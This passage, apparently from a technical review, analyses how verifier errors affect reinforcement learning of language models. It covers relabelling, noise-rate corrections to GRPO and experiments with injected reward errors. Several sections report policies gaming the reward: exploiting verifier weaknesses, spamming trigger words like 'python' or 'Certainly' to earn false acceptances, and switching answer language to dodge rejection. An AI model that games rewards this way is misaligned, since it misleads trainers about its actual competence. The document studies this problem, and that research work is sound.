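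The pattern has exceptions. Gupta and Joshi mention AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They also cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, were together worth only about two independent votes, so adding more language models may not help much either.

### Confidence thresholds and partial credit

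A designer who worries about wrong acceptances could relabel an output only when the second check is highly confident. This lowers a₂ but raises b₂. Suppose that in the running example a₂ falls from 3% to 0.5% and b₂ rises from 40% to 60%. These figures are invented, and a real second check might raise b₂ more for the same cut in a₂.

| | No relabelling | Relabel everything the second check accepts | Relabel only confident acceptances |
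|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.860 | 0.914 | 0.911 |
| Relabelled outputs that are correct, half correct overall | – | 74% | 92% |
| Relabelled outputs that are correct, one in ten correct overall | – | 24% | 55% |
| Wrong rewards per 1,000 outputs, one in ten correct overall | 14 | 32.6 | 12.9 |
| All-wrong groups of eight that cause an update | 0% | 22% | 4% |

J is almost the same under both relabelling policies, but the threshold is far safer on the hard prompt, where it cuts wrong rewards to slightly below the number without relabelling. It would make sense to set the threshold higher for prompts where the primary check accepts few answers. This only works if the second check's confidence reflects its accuracy on outputs the primary check rejected. A model in training that finds an exploitable weakness may produce wrong answers that the second check accepts with full confidence.

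Partial credit keeps every relabelling but makes it count for less, for instance by giving a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. This works as intended in a group that already contains accepted answers. In the earlier example, with two accepted answers and one relabelled, half credit lowers the relabelled answer's advantage from +1.29 to +0.44.

When every answer in a group is wrong, partial credit doesn't reduce the advantage of a wrongly accepted answer under standard GRPO. A reward of 0.5 among seven zeros gives an advantage of +2.65, the same as a reward of 1 would, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the change of scale. Partial credit therefore gives no protection in the groups where a wrong acceptance does the most damage. Cai and colleagues had to work around the same problem in rate correction. Dr. GRPO keeps the protection because it doesn't divide by the standard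 deviation, so half credit gives the wrongly accepted answer an advantage of +0.44 instead of +0.875.

Evidence from a related setting suggests that partial weight can make even a poor second signal useful. Gupta and Joshi train without reference answers, using the policy's majority vote as the answer key and a tool-based verifier to adjust the votes. The verifier's precision was only 25% to 39%, but using its verdicts as soft weights beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using them to filter out votes made the results worse. The weights influence which answer becomes the key, not the reward of a single output, so they avoid the cancellation that makes partial credit ineffective in an all-wrong group.

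## Correcting the update with an estimated error rate

Rate correction needs only the primary check's false-positive rate a and false-negative rate b, not a second verdict on each rejected output. The idea comes from supervised learning. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) showed that if you know how often each class is mislabeled, you can modify a loss function to give an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini et al., 2017) developed backward and forward versions of this correction for neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) applied the idea to control tasks, using a matrix of error rates to build an unbiased reward.

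A classifier can badly need such a correction. Suppose 30% of positive examples are labeled negative and no negative examples are labeled positive. An input that is truly positive 60% of the time will then be labeled positive only 42% of the time, and a classifier trained on these labels will predict negative. A policy has an easier task because it only has to learn which outputs receive higher rewards than others. If the errors are random and J is positive, correct outputs still receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, so a correction is less necessary.

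### The noise model

Cai and colleagues treat the checker as a noisy channel. Each output has a true reward r, which is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the channel turns it into an observed reward r̃. A correct output gets r̃ = 1 with probability 1 − b, and a wrong one gets r̃ = 1 with probability a. A single formula covers both cases:

E[r̃ | r] = a + (1 − a − b)r = a + Jr

The observed reward averages a when r is 0 and 1 − b when r is 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, wrong outputs receive 0.1 on average and correct ones 0.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to J = 0.7.

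The model assumes that all errors are random and that both rates are the same for every prompt. It also assumes that a + b is less than 1, so that J is positive.

To see what the noise does to training, let g be the direction in which the weights must move to make a given rollout more likely. The update adds up g over the rollouts, each multiplied by a coefficient such as its reward. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs always sum to 1, making some outputs more likely makes others less likely, and g averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. The expected update from the observed rewards is therefore

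E[r̃g] = J·E[rg] + a·E[g] = J·E[rg]

With J = 0.7, the noisy update is on average 0.7 times the clean one and points in the same direction. Cai and colleagues motivate their corrections by the bias that noisy rewards introduce into the gradient, which under their own model affects only the gradient's length, not its direction. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove the same scaling for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

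### The backward and forward corrections

The backward correction solves the formula for the true reward. It subtracts the false-positive rate and divides by J:

r̂ = (r̃ − a) / J

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, an accepted output gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.286, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.143. A correct output then averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 ≈ 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 ≈ 0. The corrected reward therefore equals the true reward on average, although no single output receives exactly 1 or 0.

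Dividing by J also increases the randomness. If the rates were 0.4 and 0.5, J would be 0.1, and the corrected rewards would be 6 and −4. Cai and colleagues give this as one reason for their forward correction. Their other reason is that the backward version needs both rates, which are hard to estimate.

The forward correction needs only b. It multiplies g by b − 1 for a rejected output and by b for an accepted one, so with b = 0.2 the weights are −0.8 and +0.2. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct output and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for a wrong one. On average, then, the correction acts only by lowering the probability of wrong outputs. Because g averages to zero, this has the same expected effect as raising the probability of correct ones.

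| Coefficient | Accepted | Rejected | Average for correct outputs | Average for wrong outputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Backward | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forward | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

The expected update depends only on the gap in the last column. The forward correction has the same gap as the uncorrected reward, so the two have the same expected update.

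### Estimating the rate by appeals

Cai and colleagues estimate b during training by sending some of the checker's rejections to TinyV. At each step, every rejected output has a 10% chance of such an appeal. They multiply the number of overturned rejections by 10 to estimate the total number of false negatives, F. Assuming that the checker accepts no wrong outputs, the number of correct outputs is F plus the number accepted, A, so the estimate is

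b̂ = F / (F + A)

They also add 10⁻⁵ to the numerator and 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the denominator so that the fraction is always defined. In training, they use a moving average that gives 90% weight to the previous value and 10% to the new estimate.

For example, their training configuration produces 1,024 rollouts per step, eight for each of 128 prompts. Suppose the checker accepts 400 and rejects 624, including 100 that are correct. About 62 of the rejections go to TinyV. If TinyV overturns 10 of them, F is 100 and b̂ is 100/500 = 0.2. Because the number overturned varies by chance, a single step's estimate has a standard error of about 0.05. The moving average reduces this to about 0.01, but after a sudden change in the true rate, it takes about seven steps to move halfway to the new value.

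Smoothing doesn't remove TinyV's own mistakes, which no longer change individual rewards but still change the estimated rate. If TinyV misses 40% of the correct answers it reviews and accepts 3% of the wrong ones, as in the earlier example, the expected estimate in this batch is 0.16. If only one output in ten were correct and the true rate were still 0.2, the expected estimate would be 0.33, because most of the overturned answers would be wrong.

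The published appeal statistics suggest that the estimates may have been very high. In a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the forward correction, TinyV reviewed 9.3% of all rollouts and overturned 27% of those. If the appeal probability was the default 10%, the checker must have rejected about 93% of the rollouts, and the formula gives a rate of about 0.78. For a run with appeals but no forward correction, it gives 0.49. Both are far above the 17% to 20% calculated earlier for a rule-based checker on MATH500. The training problems may have produced more false negatives, but the formula would also give 0.78 if the true rate were 0.2 and TinyV accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers it reviewed.

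In their notes on the verifier's inputs, Cai and colleagues say that TinyV's verdicts serve only to estimate the error rate, but in their discussion of the appeal statistics, they say that the same calls also recover rewards. If the calls did recover rewards, the method combined relabelling with rate correction, and its results can't be credited to rate correction alone.

### Why group standardisation cancels both corrections

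Both corrections multiply the observed reward by a positive constant and add another, so plain GRPO cancels them just as it cancels a simple rescaling. Cai and colleagues show this themselves, and El Mansouri and colleagues make the same point about the backward correction.

The table shows the effect in the earlier group of eight, where the checker rejected one of the three correct answers.

| Coefficient in the group of eight | Two accepted | Six rejected |
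|---|---|---|
| Standardised, with either correction or none | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Leave-one-out baseline, no correction | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| Leave-one-out baseline, backward correction | +1.22 | −0.41 |
| Forward weights, no baseline | +0.20 | −0.80 |

Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by passing the corrected coefficients directly to the GRPO objective. For the backward correction, they subtract a leave-one-out baseline, the average corrected reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. For the forward correction, they subtract nothing by default, because subtracting the group mean would turn it back into an ordinary update on the noisy rewards.

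### What the rate changes without standardisation

With a leave-one-out baseline, the backward correction only multiplies every coefficient by 1/J. In the table, +0.86 becomes +1.22 and −0.29 becomes −0.41, both increases of 43% in magnitude. Subtracting the constant a has no effect because the baseline contains the same constant.

The correction is therefore equivalent to giving the reward more weight in the objective. Clipping, which limits how far one update can change each token's probability, doesn't alter this because it depends on the coefficient's sign, not its size. The objective also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the starting model. Multiplying the reward term by 1/0.7 has the same effect on the balance between the two terms as lowering the penalty's coefficient from 0.001, the value in these runs, to 0.0007. The length of each step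 may barely change, since the AdamW optimizer divides its steps by a running measure of the gradient's size.

The forward weight is r̃ − (1 − b̂), the observed reward minus a constant. Subtracting a constant does not change the expected update, so the theorem's guarantee of the right direction holds for any value of b̂, however far it is from the true rate. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the expected gradient from such a constant is zero, but argue that the constant still matters in practice because of finite batches, clipping, the KL penalty, division by output length and changes in the policy.

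The constant affects the update in a finite batch. In the group of eight, the forward weights add up to −4.4, so the update mostly lowers the probability of outputs. If the checker rejects all eight, each gets −0.8, including any correct answer among them, whereas GRPO would make no update. These effects cancel over many samples, but they add noise. Dividing by length also keeps g from averaging exactly to zero. A long rejected output gets a weaker push per token than a short one, and the size of the difference depends on the estimated rate.

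None of this shows that the true rate is the best constant. A common baseline is close to the average observed reward, but 1 − b̂ is close to that average only when the policy answers nearly everything correctly. In their test with injected errors, Cai and colleagues found that the forward correction was not very sensitive to a wrong rate.

Unlike an ordinary GRPO run, a run with the forward correction doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it uses a fixed constant in place of the group mean. To credit an improvement to the estimated rate, researchers would need a control run that makes the same changes but uses an arbitrary constant. For the backward correction, the control would be an uncorrected run with the leave-one-out baseline and a tuned KL coefficient.

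### Correcting the denominator as well

El Mansouri and colleagues start from the same backward formula but also account for the effect of noise on the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. They show that noise multiplies the GRPO gradient for a prompt by Jσ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the observed ones. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, this factor is 0.70 when half the outputs are correct, 0.56 when one in ten is correct and 0.47 when nine in ten are. Noise therefore changes the relative weight of prompts in the update, even when the error rates are the same for all of them. No single learning rate can undo that, so the error rates add useful information here.

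Their solution for GRPO is to divide the corrected rewards by an estimate of σ. They take the variance of the corrected rewards within the group and subtract the part that the checker's errors contribute:

Z = Var(r̂) − [m·b(1 − b) + (1 − m)·a(1 − a)] / J²

where m is the group's average corrected reward. The correction then divides by √Z. In the group of eight with two accepted answers, Z is about 0.22, close to the 0.234 that a group with three correct answers should have.

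Z is right on average but can be far off in a small group. If the checker accepts seven of eight outputs, the formula gives an impossible variance of −0.09. El Mansouri and colleagues replace such values with a small positive number. With a value of 0.01, the one rejected output would get an advantage of −12.5, compared with −2.65 in ordinary GRPO. On a prompt that the policy nearly always solves, a lone rejection is often a false negative, so the correction could greatly increase the penalty on a correct answer.

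Dr. GRPO has no denominator to correct, and the backward correction recovers the clean expected gradient exactly. But the uncorrected gradient is J times the clean one, so when all prompts share one pair of rates, the correction again just multiplies by 1/J. Any gain over uncorrected Dr. GRPO, including the gains with reward models, must come from that larger reward term.

A wrong estimate of the rates has a similarly limited effect. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that it only multiplies the normalising factor by the ratio of the estimated J to the true J. If the true J is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.6, the update is about 17% too large.

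### What only relabelling can add

Within one prompt, rate correction gives all rejected outputs the same coefficient, so it can't distinguish the rejected correct answer in the group of eight from the five wrong ones. The backward correction also can't recover a training signal from a group in which the checker rejects every output, whereas relabelling can.

Estimated error rates can help more when they differ between prompts. Without standardisation, the noisy update weights each prompt by its own J. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, the Hugging Face checker's false-negative rate was about 8% in mathematics and 53% in general science. If a training run mixed the two subjects and the checker accepted no wrong answers, J would be about 0.92 for mathematics and 0.47 for science. Relative to mathematics prompts, science prompts would then count about half as much as they would with a perfect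 checker. Dividing each subject's rewards by its own J, rather than by an average J, would restore the balance.

El Mansouri and colleagues allow the rates to depend on the prompt in their theory, but use one pair for all prompts in their experiments. Cai and colleagues also use one running estimate of b for all prompts. Separate rates for sets, intervals and fractions would require much more labelled data, because each would need its own sample. El Mansouri and colleagues derive a sample size that guarantees an estimate of J within a given margin. For J = 0.7, a margin of 10% and 95% confidence, it is about 1,800 correct and 1,800 wrong outputs with trusted labels, though the guarantee is conservative.

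The correction fails when J is zero for some prompts, even if the error rates are known exactly. An overall false-negative rate of 20% could mean that the checker rejects one correct answer in five on every prompt, or that it rejects every correct answer on one prompt in five and none on the rest. In the second case, a global correction unnecessarily multiplies the rewards on the other four prompts by 1.25 and does nothing for the fifth. A correction specific to the fifth prompt would have to divide by zero, so only a second check can recover its correct answers.

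### When errors depend on the content

Both theorems rely on the assumption that, given correctness, the checker's errors have nothing to do with the rest of the output. Cai and colleagues show what happens without it. If w is the forward weight, then

E[wg | r] = E[w | r]·E[g | r] + Cov(w, g | r)

The theorem handles the first term on the right. The covariance measures how much the checker's verdict varies with the features of the output that the update would reinforce. It is zero for random errors but generally nonzero for systematic ones.

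Suppose a policy writes half its correct answers as fractions and half as decimals, and the checker accepts every fraction and rejects every decimal. The false-negative rate is 50%. If the checker accepts no wrong answers, the backward correction gives each fraction a reward of 2 and each decimal 0. Correct answers average 1, as they should when the error rate is right, but the update still treats a correct decimal like a wrong answer. It trains the policy to write fractions, and dividing by J doubles the strength of that training. This may do little harm on problems that have a fractional form, but the policy learns nothing from problems where it produces no form that the checker accepts.

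Systematic false positives have the opposite covariance. With the keyword checker described earlier, subtracting the average false-positive rate from every reward still gives outputs with the keyword higher rewards than those without it. The rate also rises during training. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has tested either paper's corrections against an exploitable false positive. They also cite a study in which the forward correction failed even with the true error rates, because the wrong reference answers matched the policy's typical mistakes.

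Cai and colleagues suggest using the covariance as a practical warning sign. They recommend improving the checker, as well as correcting for its error rate, if superficial features of an output predict the checker's verdict and the policy's updates can make those features more common. They also tested both corrections with errors that depended on answer format, but a good result there can't show that the correction removed the covariance, because nothing in the formula removes it.

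### How J affects the speed of learning

The remaining case for rate correction is that noise slows training down. Rad and colleagues work out by how much in a simplified model of GRPO with very large groups, no clipping and no KL penalty. If x is the probability of a wrong output for a given prompt, it changes over training at the rate

dx/dt = −η·(J/σ̃)·x²(1 − x)²

where η is the learning rate and σ̃ is again the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If J is positive, x falls towards zero, however noisy the checker. If J is zero, x stays where it is, and if J is negative, the policy gets steadily worse. Rad and colleagues summarise this as noise affecting the rate of learning but not its fate. A prompt on which the policy never produces a correct answer is an exception, because there is nothing to reinforce.

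J alone doesn't determine the speed, because σ̃ depends on the two error rates separately. Late in training, x shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the checker makes no false negatives, but only to 1/t if it makes any. With false negatives, cutting the remaining errors by a factor of ten therefore takes ten times as much total training, instead of about three times. Nearly all outputs are correct by then, so without false negatives the rewards hardly vary, and standardisation gives a rare wrong answer a very large negative advantage. Randomly rejecting correct answers keeps the standard deviation high, which weakens that signal.

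False positives cause the corresponding delay at the start. The table compares two checkers, each with J = 0.8, using results from numerically integrating the equation.

| Training time compared with a perfect checker | 20% false positives, no false negatives | 20% false negatives, no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 50% correct | 2.9 times | 1.1 times |
| From 50% to 99% correct | 1.1 times | 2.9 times |

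Over a full run, each checker doubles the training time. But a run with a fixed budget and hard problems may end before the second stage, in which case false positives would do more damage than false negatives. This may help explain why false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J in experiments by Rad and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi report.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that a policy trained on noisy rewards settles at a strictly lower accuracy, which appears to conflict with the prediction that noise doesn't affect the final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi trace the difference to the KL penalty, which stops the policy before it reaches perfect accuracy. For an objective without standardisation, the odds of a correct answer settle at the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(J/β), where β is the penalty's coefficient. If the starting model is right 30% of the time and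 β is 1, the final accuracy is 54% with a perfect checker (J = 1) and 46% with J = 0.7. With β = 0.001, which Cai and colleagues used, both are practically 100%, but training is likely to end long before accuracy gets that high.

The same equation implies that relabelling can speed up learning on easy prompts and slow it on hard ones. In the earlier example, relabelling cut the false-negative rate from 14% to 5.6% but raised the false-positive rate from 0 to 3%. On a prompt where 95% of outputs are correct, this raises the speed of learning from 48% to 66% of the speed with a perfect checker. On a prompt where 1% are correct, it cuts the speed from 93% to 47%. These figures assume very large groups. In groups of eight, most updates on the harder prompt would be zero with or without relabelling.

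## Experiments with deliberately injected errors

The theory predicts that random errors mostly slow training down, by an amount that depends on J and on the mix of error types. To test such predictions, researchers train two policies with the same settings, one on a reward they trust and the other on that reward with some values changed from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. They then score both policies with the trusted reward or on a separate benchmark, and the difference in scores measures the effect of the errors.

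Unlike a run with a real checker, this design gives exact error rates. But the trusted reward usually comes from a rule-based checker too. For instance, El Mansouri and colleagues treat exact answer matching as the ground truth. If the matching program rejects a correct answer, that answer loses its reward in both runs, so the comparison measures only the effect of the added errors.

### Random flips

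In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so training rewarded wrong answers to those questions and penalised correct ones. They used PPO, which learns a separate estimate of the expected reward instead of comparing rollouts within a group. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. The policy kept about 95% of the gain even though J averaged only 0.2 across questions.

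The very low starting score may explain part of this. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a much smaller mathematics model, scores 47.5% on the same benchmark before training, according to Cai and colleagues. So Qwen2.5-7B could probably already solve many of the problems but didn't give its answers in the format the checker needed. A policy can learn a format from the 60% of questions with sound rewards and then use it on every question.

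When half the questions were flipped, J was 0 and the policy learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But when Lv and colleagues flipped only 30%, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, compared flipping whole groups with flipping single rollouts on programming tasks scored by unit tests. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping up to 15% of the groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. J doesn't explain the larger drop, because it was higher with 10% of rollouts flipped (0.8) than with 15% of groups flipped (0.7).

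The way GRPO uses groups probably explains this. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, but if the rewards were all equal, they stay equal and the group causes no update. Individual flips can make the rewards in such a group unequal. If each of eight wrong answers has a 10% chance of a flip, there is a 57% chance that at least one earns a reward. If only one does, it gets the largest possible advantage.

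Plesner and colleagues also trained with language models as verifiers. The best reward stalled at 0.704 with a 4B-parameter verifier, compared with 0.871 with a 30B one. That gap is far larger than the drop in reward caused by the injected flips. However, Gupta and Joshi don't give the smaller verifier's error rates, so the gap could be due to more errors or more harmful ones.

Rad and colleagues varied J directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for two epochs to write Python and measured its accuracy on held-out problems. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for the clean run. The higher score with mostly false negatives fits the theory for a policy that still gets most answers wrong, but the 1.4-point difference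 is small, and the review gives no error bars for it.

Two epochs are also too few to test the claim that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged. The noisy runs ended 5 to 6 points below the clean one, and with more training they might have caught up or leveled off below it.

El Mansouri and colleagues ran the widest set of random-flip tests, mostly with Dr. GRPO. They trained five small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, or on the harder MATH dataset. The table compares their results at J = 0.3 (30% false positives and 40% false negatives) with the other two groups' results at a similar J.

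| Study | Policy and task | J | Clean run | With flips | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 | 3.8 |
| Rad and colleagues, mostly false negatives | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 0.3 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| Rad and colleagues, mostly false positives | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 0.3 | 20.8 | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 0.2 |
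| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.3 | 74.3 | 62.2 | 12.1 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 0.3 | 48.9 | 34.2 | 14.7 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.3 | 65.7 | 50.2 | 15.5 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 27.4 |

At nearly the same J, the losses range from 0.2 to 27.4 points. J clearly doesn't determine the damage by itself.

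### Why the losses in noise-corrected GRPO were larger

El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping, used a KL coefficient of 0.01 (ten times the value in Cai and colleagues' runs), and stopped after ten epochs. Gupta and Joshi suggest that this setup may explain part of the losses.

A short test supports that suggestion but doesn't settle it. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for 50 steps at three noise levels, with and without clipping. Two standard forms of clipping raised accuracy by 5.7 to 6.8 points in the uncorrected noisy runs and by 1.6 to 8.8 points in the noisy runs with a backward correction. A much tighter limit lowered accuracy in the uncorrected runs. The test included no clean run with clipping, so clipping may have protected the policy from noise or simply improved training in general.

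The KL penalty is a less likely cause than a fixed budget or unstable updates without clipping. In the noisiest case that El Mansouri and colleagues tested (β = 0.01 and J = 0.1), the formula in the previous section allows the odds of a correct answer to rise to about 22,000 times their starting value, enough to bring accuracy on almost any prompt close to 100%. The runs probably ended long before the penalty could limit their improvement.

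Each result comes from a single random seed, so chance variation also matters. Llama-3.2-3B lost 1.8 points at J = 0.7 but only 0.2 points at J = 0.3, where the noise was much heavier. This makes little sense unless other differences between runs are at least that large. Another comparison suggests that such differences can be larger. In GRPO runs with a reward model, El Mansouri and colleagues tried a version of the backward correction that standardisation cancels completely, so its updates are mathematically identical to those without correction. Its accuracy was 72.8%, against 76.5% without correction.

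The full backward correction improved all 16 of El Mansouri and colleagues' full-length Dr. GRPO comparisons with injected flips, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. In the 50-step clipping test it helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the exception had the tightest clipping and the heaviest noise. Chance would rarely produce such consistent results, but they don't show that the correction worked by removing errors. For Llama-3.2-1B with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the corrected run reached 71.0%, while the run with perfect rewards reached only 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. A simpler explanation is that the clean run would also have benefited from a larger reward term, since under Dr. GRPO the correction only multiplies that term by 1/J (here 1/0.7). Training on clean rewards multiplied by 1/0.7 would test this.

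### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira and colleagues injected both random and systematic errors, using arithmetic tasks from Reasoning Gym, a library of tasks with automatically checkable answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, random false negatives and false positives mostly delayed learning. One exception was OLMo, an open model family, which ended at a lower accuracy when the checker rejected half of all correct answers.

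When false negatives covered a whole domain, however, the policy's accuracy stopped improving, because J is zero in a domain where the checker rejects everything.

The policy could sometimes avoid a systematic rejection. When the checker rejected answers in English, the policy began to answer in Chinese, which restored its reward. But someone who asks a question in English presumably wants an answer in English, and a score based only on the final number wouldn't show the change in language.

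False positives with a trigger did the most damage. In the clean run, 85.6% of single attempts were correct. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it accepted any output that opened with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because outputs containing it didn't gain enough advantage over the rest of the group.

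Egashira and colleagues found that the damage followed the product of the advantage the trigger brings and how often the policy produces the trigger before training. A false-positive rate measured at the start can therefore be low even when the eventual damage is severe.

They also tested using an oracle's rewards on only some of the steps. With the oracle on every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required the oracle on every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger. A more reliable check on a small share of the steps may therefore not be enough once the policy has found an error it can exploit.

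Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, changed the reference answers rather than the rewards, replacing correct references with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Gupta and Joshi report that the average drop in score across five mathematics benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with 100%.

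When the supposedly wrong answers first collected as labels were checked, 16.4% turned out to be correct. They had been marked wrong because the original reference was incomplete or the comparison program had failed. Without this check, an experiment injects less noise than reported.

A wrong reference of this kind causes both types of error on the same prompt. The checker rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches the reference. If 30% of the policy's wrong answers match, J for that prompt is 1 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.3, so training pushes the policy towards the mistake. A wrong reference chosen at random would do less harm, because the policy would rarely produce it.

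This also explains why the forward correction failed in Zhu and Kang's tests even with the true error rates. Suppose a fifth of the prompts have wrong references, the checker makes no other errors, and the policy is equally accurate on all prompts. The overall false-negative rate is then 20%, so the correction gives every accepted output a weight of +0.2 and every rejected one −0.8. On a prompt with a wrong reference, the wrong answer that matches it gets +0.2 and the correct answer gets −0.8, so the update pushes the policy toward the wrong answer even though the overall rate is right.

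The loss of 9.8 points with entirely wrong references is far smaller than the theory predicts. With such references, J would be zero or negative on every prompt, so accuracy should not improve and should often collapse. One possible reason for the smaller loss is that training can still teach the answer format, since an answer must be in the right format to match even a wrong reference. However, when the models had several attempts at each problem, the trained policy solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

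### Injected-error tests of the two corrections

Cai and colleagues injected 10% false positives and 20% false negatives to test the backward and forward corrections. They trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, then averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. For each model, they compared clean rewards, uncorrected noisy rewards and the two corrections. They plot the scores instead of listing them, and they report that both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to the clean runs.

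Another test used deliberately wrong error rates in the corrections, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the policy. The true false-positive rate stayed at 0.1 while the assumed rate varied from 0 to 0.2, and the true false-negative rate stayed at 0.2 while the assumed rate varied from 0.1 to 0.3. The backward correction worked well when the assumed rates were too low and worse when they were too high. The forward correction changed little across the range.

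These results fit the view that the backward correction mainly rescales the reward. Varying one rate at a time changes the assumed J from 0.8 to 0.6, so the correction multiplies the reward by between 1.25 and 1.67, compared with 1.43 at the true rates. If smaller multipliers work about as well, the benefit can't depend much on knowing the rates exactly. That helps anyone who has to estimate them, but it weakens the case that the correction works by undoing the errors.

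Cai and colleagues then made the errors depend on format. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. It rejected 5% of correct answers in low-risk formats and 45% in high-risk ones, such as decimals or answers without a box. A hash of the problem source, the reference and the output determined whether each reward was flipped, so identical outputs to the same problem always got the same reward.

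| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average of six benchmarks | One attempt | Best of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3% | 39.7% |
| Trained without correction | 17.6% | 35.4% |
| Backward correction | 31.2% | 43.0% |
| Forward correction | 31.9% | 43.6% |

Gupta and Joshi quote 20.4% without correction and 31.2% with the forward correction, probably from another version of the paper. The table uses the version with 17.6% and 31.9%.

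The table has no run without injected errors, but the same model scored 31.6% after ordinary training on rule-based rewards. Both corrections therefore seem to recover almost all of the performance lost to the injected errors. Surprisingly, the uncorrected run ended below the untrained model, even though J was positive in both kinds of format (0.75 and 0.35). Under the theory, errors like these should only slow improvement.

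Cai and colleagues found similar damage outside mathematics. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on four general benchmarks after training it on mathematics with injected errors.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 73.9 | 55.0 | 28.4 |
| Clean rewards | 61.1 | 73.9 | 55.9 | 29.1 |
| Injected errors, no correction | 50.0 | 43.9 | 33.9 | 19.4 |
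| Backward correction | 60.8 | 73.8 | 55.6 | 28.8 |
| Forward correction | 61.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 | 29.2 |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 19.4% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer and didn't just lose some scientific knowledge. Noise that only shortened the gradient wouldn't cause such failures.

The corrections may work because they weaken the worst updates. In a group of eight wrong answers, one injected false positive gets an advantage of +2.65 under standard GRPO, +1.43 with the backward correction and a leave-one-out baseline, and only +0.2 with the forward correction. The advantage shrinks partly because the corrections avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation. If this is why they work, changing the normalisation might give much of the same protection without any estimate of the error rates.

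### How well injected errors represent natural ones

Most of these experiments inject false positives along with false negatives, whereas rule-based mathematics checkers make very few false positives. A false negative can't reward a wrong answer or cause an update in a group of eight wrong answers. Experiments that inject both kinds of error therefore probably overstate the harm from the same rate of false negatives alone. The random false negatives that Egashira and colleagues injected are closer to the errors these checkers make. They mostly delayed learning, and the one lower final result came at a false-negative rate of 50%. The average recall that Gupta and Joshi report for rule-based checkers on mathematics implies a much lower rate of 7% to 14%.

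Natural false negatives aren't random, though, which can make them either less or more harmful. A policy can learn to avoid some of them by changing its format, which wouldn't help against random rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to box their answers to satisfy the math-verify library. But a policy may have no acceptable way to express some answers, such as an explanation that the checker can't parse. Those prompts then resemble Egashira and colleagues' blocked domain, and a low average error rate would hide the problem.

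The narrow range of models is another limitation. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Qwen models can respond unusually to rewards. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

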